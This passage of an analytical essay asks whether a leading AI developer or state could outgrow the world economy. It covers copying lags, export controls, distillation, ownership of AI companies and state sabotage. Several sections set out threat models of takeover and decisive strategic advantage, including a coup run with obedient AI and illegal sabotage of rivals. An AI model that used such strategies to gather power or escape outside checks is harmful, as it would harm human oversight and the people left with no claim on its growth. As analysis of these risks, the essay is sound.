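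The laws did make copying more expensive. In an 1843 debate recorded in Hansard, a speaker estimated that foreign manufacturers who relied on smuggling had paid 50 per cent more for machinery than British ones. Once foreigners could build the machines themselves, the difference fell to 20 to 30 per cent. The same speaker pointed out that a machine cost little compared with the goods it produced, so the extra expense did only limited damage to Britain's rivals.

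A leaky export ban would do more damage in an economy where machines built other machines. If rivals had to pay 50 per cent more for all their equipment, the same spending would buy a third less of it, and they might grow only two-thirds as fast as the leader. A country that started with a quarter of world output and doubled its own output every two weeks would then reach half in under ten weeks. But if the machines could copy themselves, a rival would need to smuggle in only one complete set to start making its own.

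Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 and ended the controls on machinery in 1843. By then, according to Jeremy's *Damming the Flood* (1977), the policy had become contradictory and "incapable of enforcement". Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against being caught, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's article. The blogger stresses that Britain's customs and intelligence services were weak compared with those of the United States today. A spinning jenny was also much simpler than a machine for making chips, so these failures don't show that modern export controls must fail.

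British interests were divided too. In 1825 some manufacturers petitioned against allowing machinery exports. In debates recorded in Hansard, one speaker replied that they hadn't produced a single fact to justify their fears. The following year another argued that the export ban drove Britain's most useful machinists abroad, and that British industry would stay ahead even without it because it had coal, iron, canals and capital. A single company would find it easier to agree on secrecy, although its employees could still leave.

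### Did leaders gain less each time?

Hanson argues in *History of Transition Inequality* that early adopters gained a great deal in each transition, but less each time. At some points in early human history, at most a few thousand people became the ancestors of everyone alive today. He estimates that the first farmers contributed a large minority of later populations. He concludes that Western Europeans gained least, by less than a factor of 2.5 in descendants. He puts them at about 18 per cent of world population in 1500 and doubts that they are the ancestors of more than half of people today.

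The 18 per cent seems to be a mistake. In Maddison's tables, 18 per cent is Western Europe's share of world output in 1500, and its share of population is 13 per cent. Using 13 per cent raises the limit to nearly 4. The correction doesn't overturn Hanson's pattern, since the gains in the earlier transitions were so much larger.

A bigger problem is that Hanson counts descendants, when an argument about who produces most of the world's output should give more weight to output and income. Western Europe and the four settler countries in the table had 14 per cent of the world's people in 1500 and 12 per cent in 2001, yet their share of output rose from 18 to 45 per cent. Hanson acknowledges that they gained more in output, and a commenter on his post objected that inequality of power is what matters. Historians call the widening gap in income the Great Divergence. In 1700, income per head in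 Britain was about twice that in China. By 1950, income per head in the United States was about 22 times China's.

Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) offers three explanations for the decline. One is that fewer generations now fit into each doubling of the economy, so families or groups with an advantage have less time to multiply. The hunting economy took about 9,000 human generations to double, the farming economy about 36, and today's economy takes less than one. Hanson notes that this explanation depends on generation times. AI could reverse this, because software can copy itself in minutes.

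Hanson's second explanation is that people have become better at sharing information, so an idea can spread without its inventors displacing anyone. His third is that economies depend on one another over larger areas. He writes that Britain gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained substantially on everyone else. Maddison's figures support the claim about Britain only in the long run. Britain's share of Western European output rose from 13 per cent in 1700 to 27 per cent in 1870, then fell to 16 per cent by 2001.

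Hanson therefore expects moderate inequality in the next transition, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". In *Flexible Law Wins*, he suggests that places that can change their laws quickly may gain the most. His prediction that a basement AI won't take over seems a reasonable starting point, but it is based on a trend across very few transitions.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, considers whether AI will make the leading countries pull away from the rest, as industrialisation did. Its main evidence is that the United States leads on most measures of AI investment, performance and use. American private investment in AI was $109 billion in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China, though the Chinese government also spends heavily. It is too early to tell whether incomes will diverge as a result. The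 paper also excludes AGI, so it doesn't address the kind of growth that could let one country outgrow the rest. It was written to support an administration that wants America to win the AI race, and it ends with the president's policies for doing so.

### How quickly can followers catch up?

The same paper describes the past 25 years as a "great convergence", because many developing countries grew faster than the richest ones. Japan had done so earlier, from 1950 to 1973, when its output grew by 9.3 per cent a year and doubled about every eight years, while American output took 18 years to double. China's output grew by 6.7 per cent a year from 1973 to 2001, more than twice the American rate. A chart in Davidson's essay puts income per head in 2022 at about $47,000 in both Japan and South Korea, $19,000 in China and $52,000 in the United States.

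Followers can grow faster because they adopt technologies that others have already paid to develop. This advantage fades as they catch up. After 1973, for example, Japan grew slightly more slowly than the United States. But a leader's chance of outgrowing the world still depends on whether followers grow faster than it does, as well as on when they start.

Many countries didn't catch up. World income per head rose tenfold between 1820 and 2010 (Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden 2014, *GDP per capita since 1820*), but the gains were very uneven. American income per head was three times Africa's in 1820 and 19 times in 2001. *The Spread of Manufacturing to the Periphery 1870-2007*, by Bénétrix and colleagues, finds that poorer countries as a group narrowed the gap in manufacturing only between 1920 and 1990, at least a century after Britain industrialised. Still, a few successful followers are enough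 to prevent one country from dominating, and Britain had several within a century.

Other countries had time to copy Britain because its economy grew slowly. Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, a water-powered spinning machine, in 1769. William Pollard applied for an American patent on a version of it in 1790, 21 years later. Pollard's machine was worse than Arkwright's in one important respect, but it included two later English improvements. British output then took about three times as long to double as Pollard's application took to follow Arkwright's patent.

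Copying has sped up along with growth so far. Farming took about 3,000 years to cross Europe, or three doublings of the farming economy. Industrialisation took about 70 years to get from Britain to Germany, during which British output doubled once or twice. Hanson's first explanation assumes that copying will keep speeding up with growth, so a leader's advantage always lasts for about the same number of doublings. But two transitions are weak evidence for such a rule, and no single organisation controlled the new technology in either of them. A commenter on *Outside View of Singularity* pointed out that farming and industrial methods were easy to copy by examining them, whereas an AI developer can keep its code on its own servers.

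If output doubled every two weeks, rivals would have to copy the leader's technology within four or five days to keep their lag to Pollard's figure of a third of a doubling. If they took six months, which would be extremely fast by historical standards, the leader would have doubled its output 13 times.

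## Would rivals get the technology before the gap became permanent?

The leading American AI companies are weeks apart, and Chinese companies are several months behind them. If output doubled every year, these lags would have a fairly small effect on shares of world output. If it doubled every two weeks, a lead of several months would let the United States outgrow everyone else, unless rivals learned to copy new technology much faster than they do now. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Daniel Kokotajlo debated whether rivals could copy it that quickly.

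### Why the technology might spread

Davidson considers the spread of technology to rivals the most serious objection to the idea that one actor could outgrow the rest of the world. Copying helped Japan and China catch up in the last century, and it already happens in AI. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. The Forethought essay suggests that OpenAI helped its rivals merely by announcing o1, the first model that reasoned at length before answering, because the announcement included a graph of how extra computing improved its performance. Rivals can also train their models on the outputs of a leader's models, recruit spies, hack into the leader's computers, or buy one of its robots and take it apart.

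The leader would also find it hard to keep production at home. Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen abroad, because so many of the factories and workers that American AI would direct are there. Production would stay there as robots built more robots on site. Foreign engineers would then have direct access to the machines and could try to copy them. American companies might still try to prevent this by buying the factories or instructing their AI systems not to help anyone copy the machines.

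Davidson thinks the concerted effort needed to keep the technology from rivals would most likely come from the United States and its allies, who could extend their current export controls. A small group might also seize power in a coup, use obedient AI systems to run the government, and block any sale that would spread the technology.

### Would copying stay at human speed?

Kokotajlo replied in the comments that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If one country's technology started to advance 100 times faster than normal, foreign engineers would still need about as long as before to work out how its latest product was made and retool their factories, and by then the product would be obsolete. Some products might be too complicated for any human to understand. An AI workforce would also mean fewer people who could leak secrets. If no human needed to know the secrets,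 spies would have nobody to recruit, and they couldn't join the workforce themselves.

Davidson agreed that spying would decline, but thought it accounted for only a small part of how technology spreads. Selling products and publishing results probably matter more. He also saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than copying, since someone who copies a product starts with clues.

Kokotajlo assumed that only the leader had superintelligent AI, while Davidson assumed that other countries had something similar. Kokotajlo accepted that if Germany, France and Brazil all had equally good AI, diffusion might become almost 100 times faster.

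They then discussed AI that is six months behind the leader's. In *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, by the time the leader's AI makes algorithms improve 100 times faster than they otherwise would, a project six months behind still doesn't have AI as good as the best human researchers. Davidson estimated that such a lead might be worth as much as having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. He conceded that Germany might be too slow to catch up using Chinese AI.

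Suppose human engineers need two years to copy a machine. With AI that makes them 100 times faster, they need about a week. With older AI that makes them ten times faster, they need ten weeks, and a leader doubling every two weeks grows 32-fold in that time.

Davidson's remaining argument was that rivals would get AI about as good as the leader's once the software explosion ended. If industry still had years of fast growth ahead, they could copy the leader's machines too. Kokotajlo expected the software and industrial explosions to overlap. He thought that by the time rivals caught up in software, the leader would already own more than half of the capital that mattered for further growth.

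Followers might also be able to buy the leader's AI. If several American developers were competing, one of them would probably sell German companies a model good enough to copy American products. A single developer that also made those products would have a strong reason to refuse.

Kokotajlo added that a leader who expected a rival to catch up in six months would look for ways to slow the rival down, some of them illegal. For instance, a company might persuade the government to pool the country's computing power in one project to beat China, then arrange for the project to run the company's models. Davidson thought sabotage that kept rivals from developing superintelligence for years would be a massive advantage, and said this was probably Kokotajlo's strongest argument.

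### Secret ideas and time

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project might be able to take over even if AI progress was gradual. He thought that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier; Germany in 1939, for example, could have beaten the world of 1910. If AI made history run 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years would give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did before.

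A commenter objected that Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel in 1910, because the world economy that supplied them didn't exist yet. That objection doesn't address Kokotajlo's main reason for thinking a project could keep a technological lead, which was that leaks wouldn't speed up along with research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to build a bomb.

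Later he decided that he had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a leader has 100 ideas that a follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year. The leader is a year ahead. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 100 secrets put the leader only five weeks ahead.

How fast a lead shrinks depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own secret research. In Kokotajlo's revised model, a project discovers ideas at a rate proportional to the number it already has, but may get 90 per cent of its new ideas from public research. By the time the total number of ideas has grown tenfold, the leader's stock of secrets has grown by a factor of only $10^{0.1}$, or 1.26. A three-year lead has then shrunk to four and a half months, whereas it would still be three years if all projects kept everything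 secret.

Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a lead would be much harder than he had thought, at least when many projects contribute to progress. He still thought a company that did 30 per cent of the important research at the start could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. He also stood by his claims about leaks and spies, which he later used to argue against Davidson.

### How short would the lag have to be?

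They disagree mainly about whether the copying lag would shrink in proportion to the doubling time, as it roughly did in earlier transitions. The table shows how many times output doubles during a lag and how far ahead the leader ends up if both economies start at the same size.

| Copying lag | Output doubles every two weeks | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
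| One month | 2.2 doublings (4.5 times as large) | 0.08 doublings (6% larger) | 0.006 doublings (0.4% larger) |
| Three months | 6.5 doublings (91 times as large) | 0.25 doublings (19% larger) | 0.017 doublings (1.2% larger) |
| Six months | 13 doublings (8,192 times as large) | 0.5 doublings (41% larger) | 0.033 doublings (2.3% larger) |

To keep up, rivals wouldn't have to speed up their copying nearly as much as the economy sped up. If the economy doubled every two weeks, it would be growing almost 400 times faster than it does today, and rivals would need to cut their lag to about three weeks. If everyone else is now four to seven months behind the United States, they would have to copy five to ten times faster. Davidson could therefore be right that rivals would keep up even if Kokotajlo is right that copying speeds up much less than growth. But three weeks is still very little time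 to get a new machine, understand it and start producing it.

### How far apart are developers now?

No economy is growing fast yet, so the best current evidence comes from AI models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that combines several tests into one index, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on 27 October with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 57. The next day, the company announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* that Google had taken the lead with a model only selected users could try. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and regained first place with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*).

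First place changed hands twice in 13 days. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then passed Google's Carbon on 17 November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Which model leads also depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a set of tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology.

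OpenAI needed 20 days to pass Carbon. A company with a 20-day lead whose output doubled every two weeks would become only 2.7 times as large as a rival that started at the same size. With today's gaps between AI companies, none would outgrow the others even at that speed.

The gaps are wider between closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, and open models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI estimates the average lag in general ability, and its *Open-weight models* lists several related measurements. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' hacking skills, and *How far behind are open models?* compared results on public tests with results on private ones. Epoch AI also has estimates for Chinese models going back to 2023.

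| Models that lag | Lag behind the best closed or American models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open models on hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open models on hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open models on public tests | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
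| Open models on private tests | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

Estimates of the lag vary partly because people measure it differently. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three methods. Suppose the best American model scores 60 in January, a new one scores 66 in June, and a Chinese model scores 63 in September. The Chinese model is eight months behind if you compare it with the January model, three months behind if you compare it with the June model, and about five and a half months behind if you draw a line between the two American scores and count from the date it reaches 63.

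For most of 2026, China seemed to be catching up. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) put the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7 per cent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence, using a different measure, found a fall from 9 per cent in May to 6 per cent in June. On 9 October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent.

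When Artificial Analysis changed its tests, the gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12. By early December, Fable 5.2 had 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was in 12th place with 47. Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), points out that the same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old tests. Private test sets or held-out answers now make up 60 per cent of the index, and developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen. Chinese models may therefore already have been further behind than the old tests showed.

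Davidson and Kokotajlo's disagreement is closer to the question of whether copying has become faster as AI progress sped up. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that open models took 8.5 months to match o1, the first reasoning model. They later took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the period of reliable AI agents, and 6 months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Over the same two periods, the average time between new releases by the leading companies fell from 120 days to 51. Copying therefore sped up less than releases did, becoming 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast while releases became 2.4 times as frequent.

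This evidence partly supports Davidson, since copying did speed up, though less than the leaders' releases did. But it covers only two periods, and followers had AI nearly as good as the leaders' throughout. Kokotajlo is worried about what happens when followers' AI is much worse than the leaders'.

### What the rankings leave out

Companies often finish training a model months before they release it. OpenAI waited 218 days after finishing GPT-4 to release it, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate that 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable, its public counterpart. If a leader holds its models back for four months and a follower for one, the follower is three months further behind than it appears in a public ranking. A leader trying to outgrow the world might not release its best models at all.

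A lead in AI is also different from a lead in output, because fast growth requires robots, power stations and factories too. Suppose the leader gets AGI six months before its rival but needs another year to build enough robots. If the rival already has more factories and can build enough robots within four months of getting AGI, it starts growing fast two months before the leader. According to Caixin Global's summary of Stanford's AI Index, the United States leads China in major models, by 50 to 30, and in private investment, but China leads in robots.

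### Learning from a rival's model

A company can sell access to its AI without handing over the software. A commenter on Kokotajlo's 2019 post thought this would let a leader make money without revealing its technology. But customers can collect a model's answers and train their own model on them, which is often called distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude.

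Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether such methods could make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Distillation might let a company reach a given level of ability with several times less computing, which would narrow the gap without closing it. Distillation doesn't need much data. About 4 billion tokens, or fragments of words, are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude.

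Small copies, however, lose much of the original model's ability. R1 scored 80 per cent on a maths competition. One of its larger distilled copies scored 73 per cent, and a very small one scored 29. Followers also have to do some of their own training by trial and error. A leader can stop the copying by keeping its best model private.

Rivals can learn from published research too. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. But even a company that knew exactly what to do would need perhaps three months to train a large model. If the leader doubled every two weeks, it would double more than six times in those three months.

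AI has already made some kinds of reverse engineering much faster. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, examined security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and worked out how to attack the unpatched versions for about $1,000 per release. So a model half a year behind the best at hacking could use a published fix to work out an attack before the fix reached users. Code is much easier to examine than a chip factory, though.

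### Have governments slowed it down?

Governments have begun to restrict access to computing power and AI models. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without having to import them. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to overseas chips entirely.

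In June the US government had gone further and applied export controls to finished models. On 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Withdrawing a model also stops rivals from collecting its answers. But 19 days was too short to show whether this slowed anyone down, and Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of China's lag was at a record low that month.

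On 16 October, China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would restrict companies that deploy certain models overseas. It exempts technology that is already public and doesn't cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Foreign companies could therefore still train on a Chinese model's answers.

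It is too early to measure the effect of the November rule. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The jump in Artificial Analysis' index came before the rule and coincided with the change of tests, so it is weak evidence about the effect of controls. Qi suspects a different cause, American companies' use of their best models to speed up their own research. In April, Epoch AI thought such gains were at most noticeable, but expected them to become important within a few years. They could widen the gap even if export controls had no effect.

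If output doubled every year, a nine-month lead would still leave the United States with less than half of world output, even if every other country were as far behind as China. If output doubled every two weeks, a four-month lead would already be more than enough to give it most of world output, so controls wouldn't change the outcome unless rivals had become much faster at copying. Controls would matter most at doubling times between these two. If output doubled every three months, for example, a four-month lead over everyone else would raise the US share of world output from 25 to 46 per cent, and a nine-month lead would raise it to 73 per cent.

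## Could outsiders share in the growth, or stop it?

Outsiders would share in a leader's growth if they owned part of the leader, and outside investors already own large parts of the leading AI companies. Outsiders might also be able to stop the leader, but only early on. If output doubled every two weeks, a government with emergency powers might seize a company within one doubling, but an antitrust case could take about a hundred doublings.

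### What would a 40 per cent stake be worth?

Suppose a company produces $100 billion a year, or 0.1 per cent of world output, and outsiders own 40 per cent of it. Its output doubles every two weeks, while the rest of the world's output stays at about $100 trillion a year. To keep the sums simple, assume that robots do all the work, so everything the company produces belongs to its shareholders.

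| Company's growth | Time | Company's share of world output | Outsiders' yearly income | Outsiders' share of world income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0.1% | $100 trillion | 99.9% |
| 1,000-fold | 20 weeks | 50% | $140 trillion | 70% |
| 10,000-fold | 27 weeks | 91% | $500 trillion | 45% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 40 weeks | 99.9% | $40,100 trillion | 40% |

However large the company becomes, the outsiders' share of world income never falls below 40 per cent. A company can therefore produce nearly everything in the world while other people receive a large part of the income. Most people, though, own no shares in AI companies and would get nothing. If everyone on Earth owned an equal part of the 40 per cent, each person's stake would be worth about $5,000 a year after 20 weeks.

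Shareholders might also wait a long time for their money. Suppose a company could double every 2 weeks by reinvesting all its output. If it paid out a tenth of that output, it would double every 2.2 weeks and be half as large after 20 weeks as it would have been with full reinvestment, so it would have a strong reason to pay nothing. Shareholders could sell their shares for cash, but once the company was much larger than the rest of the world economy, outsiders could afford only a small fraction of them.

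Lenders would do much worse than shareholders. A loan at 10 per cent interest earns less than 4 per cent in 20 weeks, while the shares rise a thousandfold. The same goes for landlords and power companies that agree to a fixed price. To share in the growth, they would need to ask for shares or a percentage of output.

### Who owns the leading AI companies?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). The seven founders together own about an eighth, based on the share counts in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). More than 400 venture firms have invested, and none owns over 5 per cent. Zawya lists the state investment funds of Qatar and Singapore among the company's backers.

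Outside investors can own a claim on Anthropic's profits without controlling the company, so they couldn't make it pay those profits out, however many shares they owned. The founders hold a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the general vote and no right to profits, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Amazon's and Google's shares carry no vote. A separate trust elects four of the seven directors, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

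Some of the suppliers a fast-growing AI company would need most already own shares in one, which gives them a claim on its growth. In a private sale alongside the public one, Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares. Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $121 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, however little computing it uses. If Anthropic grew a thousandfold, the value of the shares would rise with it, but the minimum payments would stay the same.

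OpenAI is still private and has delayed selling shares to the public until the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). When it restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation held 26 per cent, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the other 47 per cent (OpenAI's *Our structure*). The Japanese investment company SoftBank has invested $64.6 billion and now owns about 13 per cent, according to the Chinese business site 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). The foundation appoints the entire board.

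If either company kept its present owners and outgrew the rest of the world, much of its income would go to the shareholders of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SoftBank, many of whom live outside the United States.

### How could outsiders lose their claim?

A company can dilute its shareholders by issuing new shares. This doesn't harm them if the buyers pay a fair price, because the company then has more money. But if it doubled the number of shares and gave the new ones to insiders, an outsider's 40 per cent stake would fall to 20 per cent. If Amazon converted all its Anthropic notes into shares, its stake in the company would rise to 23.6 per cent and everyone else's would shrink by about a tenth.

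The parties can also rewrite the agreement. Under OpenAI's old structure, investors could keep profits of up to 100 times their original stake, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. If a $1 billion stake had earned $1,000 billion, the investor would have kept $100 billion and the nonprofit would have received the rest. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the restructuring removed this cap. The nonprofit instead got ordinary shares and a right to an undisclosed number of additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

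The new terms are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI grows moderately, since the nonprofit would have received little or nothing under the cap. They are probably much worse if OpenAI grows a thousandfold, which is the outcome the cap was meant for. OpenAI had to negotiate the change with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but the promise to share an extreme windfall still changed before any such windfall arrived.

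Default is mainly a danger to lenders and suppliers. A company that had grown a thousandfold could easily pay its old debts, so it would default only if it chose to and no court could stop it. Shareholders might lose out if managers moved the company's best AI into a new company that the managers owned outright. The shareholders could sue, but they would need a government strong enough to enforce the judgment.

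Governments can cancel claims too. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. According to Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026 that the American public take half the shares in companies such as OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Sanders that he supported public ownership, but not as much as 50 per cent. If the companies issued new shares to do this, outsiders with 40 per cent would be left with 20. Americans would gain at the expense of foreign shareholders, who can't vote in American elections.

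### What could Germany tax?

People who own no shares might still benefit if production takes place in their country, as it would if American AI companies sold their services to German factories. In his Forethought essay, Davidson points out that a ban on such sales would greatly reduce the American companies' revenue and might cause them to lose business to Chinese companies.

Germany could tax the factories even if American companies bought them. A tax on profits would be easy to avoid, because the American owner could charge its German factory so much for AI that no profit remained. A tax on output would be harder to avoid but would slow growth. If Germany took a tenth of the factories' output, untaxed factories elsewhere would be twice as large as the German ones after 20 weeks. Owners could also escape the tax by moving, since robots that could build a factory in days could rebuild it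 across the border. Germany would do better to tax land and sunlight, which owners can't move.

How much German firms kept before tax would depend on competition between AI developers. Suppose the best AI would let a factory produce an extra $100 million a year and costs $10 million a year to run. A developer with no competitors could charge almost $100 million for it. Two developers with equally good AI would undercut each other until the price was close to $10 million, leaving the factory with about $90 million. If the second-best AI cost the same to run but added only $80 million, its developer could charge $10 million and leave the factory with $70 million, so the leader couldn't charge more than about $30 million. The leader's profit would then be about $20 million, the difference between what the two AIs add.

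Suppliers also benefit from competition between developers, who have to outbid one another for chips, electricity and land. Amazon, Google and Microsoft take a cut of sales through their cloud marketplaces, which accounted for about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

The leading developers are now only weeks apart, so none of them could keep most of the gains for long. A developer several months ahead could charge far more, or might refuse to sell at all if it wanted dominance more than profit.

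### Would a government step in first?

Christiano thought a dominant company was more likely to have its assets taken by force than to seize other people's. In his comment for Katja Grace's reading group, he added that a sophisticated AI might do fairly well in an all-out conflict with a completely unprepared world, but he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

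Davidson also expects a government to have strong security reasons to intervene, because a company could convert its factories to military production. The company would lobby, fight antitrust cases in court, and try to make the government depend on its services. Some past cases suggest that delay alone might be enough to keep the government from stopping it.

| Decision | Time it took | Two-week doublings in that time |
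|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board dismisses Altman and he returns, 2023 | 4 days | 0.3 |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | 13 days | 0.9 |
| OpenAI negotiates its restructuring with two attorneys general | nearly a year | about 25 |
| US antitrust case over Google's search engine, from lawsuit to ruling | nearly 4 years | about 100 |

A company that doubled every two weeks would take 13 weeks to go from 1 per cent of world output to half. That is long enough to issue an emergency order but much too short to finish an antitrust case. If the company doubled every year, the same rise would take more than six years, which is long enough for the case to finish.

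Legal power to act quickly might not be enough. OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss Altman, but employees revolted, investors objected, and he was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. A government that relied on the leader's AI to run its tax system or its army might also have to back down.

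Deciding quickly also makes mistakes more likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to keeping the old pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. It quotes Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile negotiations and believed that if the Americans had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". AI advisers might speed up the analysis, but people would still have to read it and agree.

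The US government has become more willing to own companies. It took a 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025 and considered taking over Spirit Airlines in 2026. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that a government that owned half of an AI company would have a reason never to let it fail. The government would also profit from the company's growth, so it would have less reason to slow that growth.

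Nationalisation could even make it easier for one actor to outgrow the world, because the company's lead would pass to a country that already produced a quarter of world output and so needed a much shorter head start.

Foreign governments would then have to resist together. At first their combined output would be three times the leader's, but after ten weeks the leader's would be ten times theirs. They could embargo the parts the leader still bought abroad, or seize its foreign factories. But each government would be tempted to make a separate deal, and the leader could offer generous terms to the first one that did.

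If outsiders might resist, the leader has a selfish reason to share. Suppose a company thinks governments are 60 per cent likely to seize it if it keeps everything, but only 10 per cent likely if outsiders own 40 per cent. On average, its owners can expect to keep 40 per cent of its future value if they don't share, and 54 per cent (90 per cent of 60 per cent) if they do. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may already be seeking this kind of insurance, including against regulation. Once no one can stop the leader, the insurance is worth nothing to it, and it may want its shares back.

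### Could rival states sabotage the leader?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that rival powers would disable any AI project that seemed about to give one state control of the others. Each state would then have little reason to try for dominance, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The paper calls this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

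A rival might begin by spying on the developer. It could then use insiders or hackers to secretly corrupt a model's training, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling system or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in this situation because attack is much easier than defence. Data centres above ground can't be protected from hypersonic missiles. Building them deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and it wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal employees. A single worried rival would also be enough to carry out an attack. They recommend that states agree in advance on what would provoke each kind of attack, allow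 inspections, and build data centres far from cities.

Sabotage seems better at stopping an AI project than at stopping an economy already growing fast. If an attack destroyed nine-tenths of the leader's factories and the rest kept doubling every two weeks, the leader would regain its old size in under seven weeks. If they doubled once a year, recovery would take more than three years. An attacker could do more damage by hitting something hard to replace, such as the only factory that made advanced chips, but the leader would have fewer of these weak points as it grew.

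It is also unclear what would justify an attack. Davidson points out that a country could outgrow the world without acting aggressively or breaking any international norm. Its output would rise smoothly, and its data centres might also serve ordinary customers. If the leading country had nuclear weapons, it might respond to an attack on its data centres with war, so a rival that wasn't sure it was about to be overtaken would have good reason to wait. But if output doubled every two weeks, the leading country could be too far ahead to stop after a couple of months.

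For these reasons, I think the threat of sabotage makes a state less likely to race openly to build superintelligence, but gives outsiders much weaker protection against being outgrown afterwards.

### Wouldn't it set a dangerous precedent?

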